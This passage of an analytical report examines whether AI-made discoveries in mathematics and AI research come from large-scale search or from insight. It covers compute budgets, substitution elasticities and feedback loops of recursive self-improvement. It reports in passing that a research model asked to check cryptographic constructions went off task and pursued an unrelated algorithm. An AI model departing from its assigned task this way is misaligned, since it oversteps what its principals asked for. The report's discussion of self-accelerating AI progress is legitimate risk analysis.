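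The algorithm calculates selected entries of the product of two long, thin grids of numbers. Calculating those entries one at a time is slow, and the usual fast methods calculate every entry. Claude started from a fast method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which uses a 1981 algebraic identity of Arnold Schönhage's. The method splits the multiplication into smaller and smaller ones, like a branching tree. The new algorithm skips every branch that contributes only to unwanted entries. With most identities, this saves too little to be useful, but Schönhage's lets many wanted entries share the same branches.

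Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. All the ingredients were over forty years old, so the discovery looks like one of Weitzman's combinations of existing ideas. But besides choosing the right identity, someone had to notice which of its properties made the saving possible.

The record of the effort is unusually clear. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal research model to check and improve some cryptographic constructions. The model instead developed the algorithm in a single session of 16 million output tokens (words or parts of words), with no human input. The two researchers then simplified and strengthened it and derived further results. About ten days later, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (Karingula and Lovett, 2026) gave a shorter argument with weaker exponents, after a large group of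 AI agents had explored alternative proofs. People therefore understand this discovery well, although they didn't guide it.

### Fourier transforms and four thousand problems

The fast Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies, and has taken about n log n operations since 1965. In early October 2026 OpenAI published a faster method, though Cook (2026) writes in *Faster Fourier Transform* that it is faster only in a "VERY theoretical sense". A second result on 24 November almost exactly determined the minimum number of operations for circuits built from weighted sums. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that this minimum is n times the square root of log n, up to very small extra factors. Half of this result is a proof that no such circuit can do better. A program can find a good circuit by testing candidates, but it can't rule out all the others that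 way, so the proof had to cover every possible circuit.

OpenAI has published little about how its model found most of its results. On 6 October it released hundreds of papers, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, examined the material released with them. Only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 major open problems and reported results on 372, or 9.3%, while an earlier announcement had given a success rate of 45%. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of the 4,000.

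Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000 of computing. If the failures cost as much as the successes, OpenAI spent about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem on which it made progress. That is very cheap for mathematics that had resisted experts. The failures also mean that part of the search was for problems the method could solve. A method tried on 4,000 problems may make progress on 372 of them and still be unable to solve a particular problem chosen in advance.

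Some of the 372 may still have needed a new idea. In May, OpenAI used methods from algebraic number theory to disprove Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *Calabi-Yau at 50* notes that people in the field didn't usually use those methods. Only 21% of the October results were counterexamples, so most didn't come from finding one lucky object.

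### The Aaronson-Ambainis and Riemann proofs

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture implies that, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, quantum computers can't manage with exponentially fewer reads of the data than ordinary computers need. The Quantum Insider reported in November 2026 that a startup called Physical Superintelligence had proved it with a research system running a non-public Anthropic model, which found the proof on the third day of a run. According to Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who proposed the conjecture, experts have gone through the proof and understood it. Because a system can run many agents in parallel, the number of attempts in those three days could be anything from a handful to many thousands.

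Progress on the Riemann hypothesis, a precise claim about how the prime numbers are spread out, is harder to attribute to a lucky choice of problem, because people had named it as a test for AI decades in advance. Anthropic describes how Jarred Sumner, a staff member who isn't a mathematician, told a research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Over two sessions and 31 million output tokens, the model produced a new lower bound but not a proof. Then in October, an AI model proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and experts managed to work through the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

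Alpöge announced the full proof on 20 November. He says he combined two ideas from a simplified version of the problem and guided Claude to a setting where they might work together. The argument derives from one Sergei Stepanov used on an analogous problem. Stepanov's method depends on counting certain solutions several times, and there is no obvious way to do that with whole numbers. The two ideas led Alpöge and Claude to consider chaining together operations called theta lifts to get the same effect. Claude suggested how long the chain should be, which Alpöge thinks will astonish other mathematicians. He writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

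Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October with a result from OpenAI and, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, ends on 16 November. So the proof took 41 days, and it drew on a rival's published work and Alpöge's years of preparation. This looks more like a collaboration between two skilled mathematicians than like sampling. But the account comes from one participant, who compiled the timeline with Claude's help, and it leaves out how many dead ends there were. Alpöge also admits that he hasn't yet mastered much of the mathematics.

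Yates (2026) suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the proof may be mathematics' Move 37, the move in AlphaGo's 2016 match that at first baffled professional players. The comparison also fits how the move was found, since AlphaGo relied on both search and trained judgement.

### Telling sampling from insight

These results may have come from very large-scale sampling, in which a model that has learned most published mathematics generates many plausible combinations of known methods and a few of them work. Or the model may have had an insight into the problem that led it to the approach that worked.

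The token counts limit how much sampling each effort could have involved. The table shows how many ideas would fit into each effort if developing one far enough to see whether it works takes 10,000 or 100,000 tokens.

| Effort | Output tokens | Ideas at 10,000 tokens each | Ideas at 100,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical OpenAI result from October | 1 to 20 million | 100 to 2,000 | 10 to 200 |
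| The 3SUM and shortest-path algorithm | 16 million | 1,600 | 160 |
| The first attempt at the Riemann hypothesis | 31 million | 3,100 | 310 |

The model could reject many more ideas after a sentence or two, but rejecting an idea without working it out takes judgement, which brute force lacks. A few thousand serious attempts is a negligible number compared with the 3 × 10⁴⁹ maps in the Jacobian case. So brute force can't be the explanation, at least within a session.

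It is harder to say whether the selectivity came from understanding. A model might pick Schönhage's identity because it recognized that the identity's branches overlap, or because the problem resembled others where that identity had helped. If the full working shows that the model wrote down a correct reason why an approach should succeed before checking it, that would be insight by this report's definition. A summary written afterwards can't show this, because a lucky find also looks well motivated once someone has explained it.

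The success rate per attempt would also help, and developers could easily measure it by giving the same model the same problem a hundred times, without the solution. If the model never succeeded, its success rate would probably be below 3%, and the original discovery may have been one success among many unreported attempts. If it succeeded thirty times using the same approach, luck would be a poor explanation for the discovery.

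Developers would also have to publish their failures. The 3SUM session sounds impressive by itself, but Anthropic hasn't said how many other sessions went off task and found nothing. The gap between OpenAI's rates of 45% and 9.3% shows how much the rate depends on which problems are counted.

On present evidence, the 3SUM algorithm and the Riemann proof probably involved insight, because there were few attempts compared with the number of alternatives, and there were specific mathematical reasons why the successful steps worked. OpenAI's October release as a whole looks more like a search over problems by a model that had a fairly high chance of solving each one.

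### What an exact checker adds

Someone has to pick out the correct candidates, however they were produced, and mathematics has a great advantage here. A mathematician or an AI model can write a proof in Lean, a programming language for proofs, so that a small, well-tested program can check every step. Suppose a search produces 100,000 candidate proofs, ten of them correct. The table shows what happens if a test passes all ten but also some of the wrong ones.

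| Share of wrong candidates that pass | Wrong candidates that pass | Chance that a passing candidate is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,999 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 50% |
| None | 0 | 100% |

With an imperfect test, ten times as many candidates produce ten times as many correct and wrong answers, so the last column doesn't change and someone still has to sort the answers by hand. An exact test accepts only correct answers, so a bigger budget can make up for a lower success rate by allowing more attempts.

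Exact checking also makes very long arguments possible. The Riemann proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). If a careful author made one mistake per million lines and nobody could detect the mistakes, the chance of a flawless proof would be about 1 in 24 million. With Lean, an agent can fix each mistake as it occurs and build on the parts that have passed, like Simon's second watchmaker. The day after the announcement, a group of independent mathematicians confirmed the proof by running several checking programs, long before anyone could have read it.

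The proof checker Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement as written, but that statement may differ from the original problem. When Leech and colleagues wrote their article, nobody had confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems. Only 42% of the October results had a complete Lean certificate, and OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

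An exact test doesn't necessarily guide the search. Lean can detect that a proof is incomplete, but not whether its strategy is promising, and the Jacobian determinant is easy to check but gives a searcher almost no clues. An exact test makes more attempts worthwhile only if the model already has a reasonable chance of success on each.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. That seems likely for testable tasks, but only some parts of AI research can be definitely tested. A program can time a piece of code exactly, but a developer can't establish what will work in a large model by repeating small training runs.

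## How much compute a discovery needs

Testing whether an idea improves an AI system usually means training a model with it, which takes compute. If discoveries come from brute-force search, each one should have taken a great deal of experimental compute, whereas a few runs might have been enough if somebody understood in advance what would work.

### Thirty-six innovations

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. All of them concern pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. For each innovation, Barnett calculated the total compute used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it, including those trained only for comparison. The table gives some examples.

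| Innovation | Year | What it does | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | 2015 | Splits text into common fragments | 9 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer | 2017 | Basic network design | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| ZeRO | 2019 | Saves memory when many chips train one model | Almost none |
| SwiGLU | 2020 | Shazeer's gated layer | 5.6 × 10²⁰ |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | Speeds up an existing calculation | 6.2 × 10²⁰ |
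| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | Divide compute between model size and data | 1.05 × 10²³ |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | Trains a model to predict several words ahead | 3.9 × 10²³ |

The transformer's inventors used one machine with eight chips. A single H100 running at top speed could do all their published experiments in about eleven hours. One attempt at a *TasteVal* task has about three and a half times that much compute.

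Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no compute. Eight of those nine are more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics, so nobody had to train a whole model to check that the results were as good. Such innovations can still require a lot of hardware for a short time. One team had the equivalent of about 480 H100s when it developed a method of splitting a model across chips.

The other 27 innovations took about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, a quarter of it for multi-token prediction. That is about 7% of the compute used to train GPT-4, and 0.3% of that used to train Grok 4. On these figures, making a discovery takes far less compute than training the models that use it.

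But Barnett found that the compute per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), leaving out innovations that took almost no compute. Compute per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers must also have been spending more on each innovation. Ideas that needed little compute may have been running out. But researchers with more hardware also tended to use more compute, and Barnett thinks they could probably have managed with less. Training compute for leading language models has grown about twice as fast since 2020, so the compute used for a typical discovery has been shrinking relative to that of a large training run.

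### The missing failures

Barnett's figures cover only the experiments that researchers published alongside an idea that worked. This is a serious gap when estimating the compute a search needs, because failed attempts use most of it.

Barnett acknowledges this and calls the figures a lower bound on the compute researchers used. The figures also leave out later tests in larger models, the earlier research that each paper built on, and any discoveries that companies like OpenAI have kept secret.

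If each innovation really took a hundred times its published compute, all 36 together would have taken about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 30% of the compute used to train Grok 4. If the multiple were a thousand, they would have taken three times Grok 4's training compute. Nobody knows the true multiple. Researchers tend to drop bad ideas early, while the models are still small, so a failure probably uses less compute on average than a success, but there may be very many failures.

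### What companies spend on experiments

Company budgets include the compute spent on failures. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. It took the total, about $5 billion, from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors, which included projections for the last part of the year. It estimated the cost of the final runs from the hardware. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million, out of roughly $500 million for the final runs of all the models OpenAI released.

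The remaining 90% is an upper limit on the share that went to experiments, partly because it also includes models that OpenAI never released. If the share is still near that level, the sums are now very large. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, though this also covers running models for customers.

Over about a year, the Chinese company MiniMax spent only $141 million on research and development compute, and Z.ai, also Chinese, spent only $216 million. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the leaders to need fewer experiments, because they can learn from others what works. MiniMax fits this expectation, with 22.6% of its spending going to final runs, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model. Without its video models, the share could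 be as low as 12.2%.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports measured compute use for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Development took 6.85 million of the 8.34 million chip-hours, or 82.2%. Development here means failed runs, tests of settings and data, and experiments that remove one component to see whether it matters. The figure excludes the generation of artificial data, which the institute did on other hardware.

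Development took only about half of the compute for an earlier series of the institute's models. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the number of training stages, since researchers have to choose settings and data for each one. Development took 68.5% of the compute in pretraining, where the final runs are very large, and 97.5% in the next stage, which uses smaller amounts of carefully chosen data.

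Developing Olmo 3 took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP even if the chips averaged only a fifth of their top speed, which is over three times the published compute behind all of Barnett's innovations. Much of Olmo 3's compute went into finding settings and data that suited known methods, so a developer can evidently spend most of its compute on trial and error without inventing anything.

### Gains that grew with the budget

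Anson Ho and others estimated in 2024 that algorithmic progress had made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used test scores instead and found a higher but broadly consistent rate of improvement. These estimates suggest a steady stream of new ideas.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify which ideas had produced the gain. They took a small modern transformer, swapped one component at a time for an older alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most of the newer components saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the savings together, including the switch to transformers, gives a factor of 21.7, but the actual combined saving was a factor of 7.9 because the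 individual savings overlapped.

They then trained models of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, to see whether any of the savings grew with scale. They compared a modern transformer, a transformer without four of the main improvements made since 2017, and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in order and updates a memory as it goes. As compute increased, the two transformers improved at almost the same rate, so the later improvements reduced the compute needed by a roughly constant factor. The LSTM improved more slowly. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a fairly high error level, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

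Suppose a model's error, above the minimum that no model can avoid, is proportional to 1/C^a with the old method and 1/C^b with the new one, where C is training compute and b is larger than a. To match a model trained with the new method and compute C, the old method needs compute proportional to C^(b/a). The new method therefore reduces the compute needed by a factor that grows as C^(b/a − 1). If b/a is 1.25, that factor is ten times as large for a developer with 10,000 times as much compute.

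Gundlach and colleagues found one other saving that grew with scale, from dividing compute better between model size and data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study concluded that model size and data should grow equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of switching by assuming that developers had followed the 2020 advice.

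The next table extrapolates all these savings to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. Because savings multiply, the table also gives the number of times each one halves the compute needed.

| Change | Factor saved | Halvings |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 8.5 |
| From Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 | 1.4 |
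| Together | about 3,360 | 11.7 |

The two changes whose benefit grows with scale account for 88% of the halvings. If that is right, much of what looked like a stream of new ideas from 2017 to 2023 was developers getting more out of two existing ideas by training larger models. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the algorithmic progress since 2012 may have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about 20, less than the gain from ten years of hardware improvement.

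The measured rate of progress also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network processes each word. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers train such models with more compute every year, the models' advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year. Their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of about two, so that comparison shows no progress.

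Together with Barnett's data, these results show that the compute a discovery takes may have little to do with its value. The Chinchilla study used about 2,600 times as much compute as the published experiments on the transformer, but the resulting saving in compute was about a hundredth as large. The transformer is clearly better than an LSTM even in small models. At the scales Kaplan's team had tested, however, following their advice works about as well as following Chinchilla's, so only large experiments could reveal the difference. A discovery takes little compute to test if its benefit appears in a small model. Some methods may also make small models worse and large ones better, and a search that used only small models would reject them.

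The factor of 352 relies on a very long extrapolation from tiny models. Gundlach and colleagues checked that the two changes would still account for most of the gain if the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's rates of improvement were 25% larger or smaller. But people have spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time learning to scale LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The study also leaves a factor of 6.5 of the estimated 22,000 unexplained, and it included no experiments on training data. Epoch AI thinks better data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress. Finding better data also takes experiments, as the Olmo 3 figures show.

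### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Researchers who think harder about each experiment may need fewer experiments. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. Suppose compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The elasticity is the percentage by which a company would then increase its compute per researcher to make the same progress at the lowest cost.

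An elasticity of zero means that the company needs compute and researchers in fixed proportions, as a taxi firm needs a driver for every car. If the elasticity is above one, enough extra researchers can make up for any shortage of compute. If it is below one, a fixed amount of compute limits how fast the company can progress, no matter how many researchers it has.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to pay, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. The estimate is 2.58, which would make researchers a very good substitute for compute.

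But the models were growing at the same time, and progress may depend on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. The cost of each such experiment rose faster than pay, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. On that assumption, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing unless the company also runs more large experiments.

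The data can't show which assumption is right. Whitfill and Wu didn't have figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio the press had reported for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates research compute from training compute. The ratio is also unlikely to have been constant. At the Allen Institute, development used about as much compute as the final runs for one series of models, and 4.6 times as much as the final runs for a later series. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that such a change could make their estimate for large experiments badly wrong.

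Ho and Whitfill have since argued that the best way to improve the evidence is to run experiments on the question. A company could, for example, give equally able teams different amounts of compute and compare their progress.

### Nine hundred times the labour

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The researchers imagined that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced each employee. This would provide 900 times as much labour but no more skill, and compute for experiments would grow only at its usual rate. They guessed that AI would progress 2 to 20 times faster. Most said that the main limit would be the time experiments take to run.

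They disagreed widely about how much more researchers could learn from each experiment by thinking better. One expected a speed gain of only 5% from running experiments at smaller scale wherever possible, while another expected a tenfold gain. Estimates of the gain from better experimental design ranged from 10% to fivefold. These disagreements are largely about research taste and how far to trust small tests. Forethought cautions that it found the five through its own contacts and that they probably represent people who expect fast progress.

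A standard economic formula can translate their guesses into elasticities. If K is compute and L is labour, and both equal 1 today, the pace of progress is

(½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and σ is the elasticity. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L. The table shows how many times faster progress would be if labour increased and compute stayed the same.

| Elasticity | 900 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
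|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 3.7 | 4 |
| 0.71 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 30 | No limit |

The researchers' guesses of 2 to 20 correspond to elasticities from 0.5 to about 0.94. The conversion is rough because the formula gives labour and compute equal weight and the interviews allowed compute to keep growing. Still, all five seem to have thought compute would hold back progress, but that extra labour would be far from useless.

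Epoch AI researchers had earlier cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and equipment in American manufacturing, which would let AI progress become at most about six times faster. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Tom Davidson argues that such figures are too low for AI research. They come from factories where the ratio of labour to equipment varied only about twofold, and they describe what happens when a firm hires more workers, not smarter ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company instead of the median one, and their median answer was six times.

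Davidson also argues that compute isn't really fixed, because a company that makes its algorithms twice as efficient can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. He thinks the elasticity is most likely between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, he says, compute makes little difference until labour has increased about 100,000-fold. By the same formula, though, progress at 900 times the labour would be 10 times faster with an elasticity of 0.83 and 30 times faster with an elasticity of 1, which is already a threefold difference. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that better software alone could be worth a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year.

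A reader who commented on Davidson's article doubted that the formula works over such large changes. The formula treats labour and compute alike, so it also limits what extra compute can do. If an AI company had today's staff but its only computer was a man with an abacus, an elasticity of 0.71 would mean that replacing him with any number of modern chips would speed up progress at most 5.7 times, which is absurd.

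One objection to Davidson is that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and more efficient algorithms don't let a company run more of them. He answers that algorithmic progress didn't slow down over the past ten years, even though the world could run fewer and fewer such experiments because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute. Gundlach and colleagues' results weaken this answer. If the measured progress came mostly from training larger models, it could have stayed steady even while researchers were short of large experiments. A company with unlimited AI researchers and no new chips might still find another idea as good as the transformer, but it would lose the gains developers have been getting from old ideas by training with more compute every year.

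## Whether AI doing AI research could produce capabilities nobody foresaw

Even a company that is short of chips can use AI systems as researchers to try many more ideas than its staff could, and any of those attempts may produce an unexpected result. A result can be unexpected in three ways: people may know what they are looking for but not which attempt will find it, a method may work without anyone understanding why, or the gain may appear in an ability nobody was testing.

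### Unpredictable, unexplained and untested

In a search, it is nearly always impossible to predict which attempt will succeed, because a searcher who could wouldn't need to test the rest. The number of successes can still be predictable. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance, 100,000 independent attempts give ten successes on average, and the number falls between 4 and 16 about 96% of the time. Someone who knows the number of attempts and the success rate can therefore plan for a success without knowing which attempt will produce it. The size of the success is harder to plan for. With a heavy-tailed distribution like the one in Jones's example, one new record in nine is at least three times the old one, and one in a hundred is at least ten times the old one.

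By contrast, whoever has an insight knows what to try, but nobody else can predict when it will come, as with the missing idea that Byrnes expects.

Search also makes unexplained successes more likely, because it selects methods by their scores, whether or not anyone knows why they work. Examples of unexplained successes include Shazeer's gated layers and the learning rule found by Google DeepMind's search. People who don't know why a method works can't easily tell where it will stop working or what else it will change. They may find out later, as they did with the Jacobian counterexample, but a company could train several models with the method before then.

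It is less clear whether search produces more gains in untested abilities than insight does. The usual reply is that it doesn't, because search improves only what its evaluator scores. If the score is the speed of a piece of code, search will find faster code, and there is no reason to expect that code to be better at chemistry too. An insight is more likely to carry over, because a reason that holds in one place often holds elsewhere. For example, "Attention Is All You Need" tested the transformer mainly on translation, but the design later worked well in many other areas.

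This reply holds for narrow scores, but some scores are broad. Karpathy's autoresearch, for example, scored changes by how well a small model predicted text, and a change that improves prediction may improve arithmetic, chemistry and persuasion at the same time. So for this kind of surprise, the breadth of the score probably matters more than whether the method came from search or insight. The number of abilities people check afterwards also matters.

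### What the agents do now

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how its researchers use AI agents. Its September post *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the agents were doing 3.1 working days of work for every one done by humans. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though they had more compute. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. People also had to step in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

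In a November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

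These rates matter most when a project needs several tasks in a row. If failures were independent, agents would have completed a chain of five tasks, each two to four hours long, without help about 0.06% of the time in March and 2% in October. If they succeeded at 79% of tasks, they would complete 31% of such chains.

In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. But the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is still much worse at choosing goals. Engineers were contributing eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the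 gain in productivity.

So agents have increased the testing of ideas more than the supply of new ones. Epoch AI found something similar in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), when it gave six recent models tasks from its staff's work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings.

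A thousand agents that reuse the same ideas make far fewer than a thousand independent attempts. Relying on a first attempt also gives up the main advantage of search, though a company can fix that by making the agent try again. Epoch AI also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work, which may be harder to fix. A company that used them to judge research might keep the wrong results.

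### Anthropic's faster progress

The best outside evidence on whether all this work speeds up AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

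METR relied heavily on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score. The index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

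METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up in Anthropic's progress. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If so, Anthropic would be progressing only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. But METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

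Large-scale reasoning training, rather than AI agents, could plausibly explain why Anthropic's progress sped up in late 2025. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Agents were too weak then to have caused that. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later, since its progress sped up by about the same factor. METR accepts that other factors probably contributed in late 2025. A second speedup at Anthropic would weaken the reasoning-training explanation, because a company can switch to that kind of training only once.

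Outsiders can't settle the question from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a note in the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other developers.

One earlier surge in capability almost certainly didn't come from AI doing research. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic attributing the gains it could identify to human research. The company interviewed the people involved, who confirmed they had made the advances without significant help from AI. It wouldn't describe the advances, so outsiders can't tell whether they came from insight or from a long series of trials. Mowshowitz's explanation, a larger model, may still account for part of the jump.

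### A loop that feeds itself

AI progress could speed up much more if better AI made the research faster, which made the next AI better still. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked how strong this feedback has to be before progress keeps accelerating without any more people or chips. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on a common scale. One point is about the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. The loop has three steps:

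1. A more capable model increases research effort, meaning the combined effect of people, AI agents and experiments.
2. More research effort improves algorithms. Effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that 1% more effort eventually makes algorithms 1% more efficient.
3. More efficient algorithms make the next model more capable. Judging by the effect of extra training compute, a 1% gain in efficiency is worth about 0.065 points.

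Suppose one extra point of capability raises research effort by 15%, which makes algorithms about 15% more efficient. At 0.065 points per 1% of efficiency, that adds about one more point of capability, matching the initial gain. If each point adds less than one more, the gains shrink each round and the process fades, whereas if it adds more than one, the gains grow.

The table shows what happens after a one-point gain from outside the loop, such as a clever human idea, if everything else stays the same.

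| Extra research effort per point | Points returned by the first round | Total gain after all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.33 | 1.5 points |
| 9% | 0.59 | 2.4 points |
| 12% | 0.78 | 4.5 points |
| 14% | 0.91 | 11 points |
| 16% | 1.04 | No limit |

Near the threshold, a small change has a large effect, as in Yudkowsky's example of the nuclear chain reaction. Going from 5% to 9% adds about one point to the total, while going from 12% to 14% adds more than six. Someone who watched only the final gains would have little warning that the threshold was near.

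Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been at most about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, they would have become about nine times as productive.

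The fourfold figure is very probably too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, and Cunningham and colleagues note that labour is only one input to research. But an average over 16 points could miss a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. A twofold gain over the same eight points would mean 9% each. So the estimate is good evidence that the loop was too weak over the whole period, but much weaker evidence about the newest models. Cunningham and colleagues also think the effect is growing, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

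The second step is also uncertain, because it uses estimates of progress from before agents did much research. If compute and labour are poor substitutes, extra AI labour will add less and less. Another problem is that Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest savings grew with scale. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to use them, so a company with a fixed supply of compute would eventually stop making progress, however many ideas its agents had.

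### Growth spurts

Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model training than others, and this could cause what they call growth spurts, in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls.

Suppose training a model consists of two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. The first time AI halves the compute that process uses, the total falls from 100 units to 75, so a company can train a third more models with the same chips. The second halving lowers the total to 62.5, which allows another 20% more models, and the third lowers it to 56.25, which allows another 11%. The total can't fall below 50, however good AI gets at this process. A spurt of progress can also end because a process is near its limit. If a piece of code already uses a chip at half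 its top speed, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

Cunningham and colleagues expect the fastest gains in work that is quick to check, such as making a finished model run faster. A new architecture takes longer to check because someone has to train models with it, perhaps large ones. OpenAI's agents failed at most of the complex inference coding tasks, which doesn't fit this expectation neatly. But a low success rate need not prevent fast gains, because a company can test code quickly and keep only the attempts that work.

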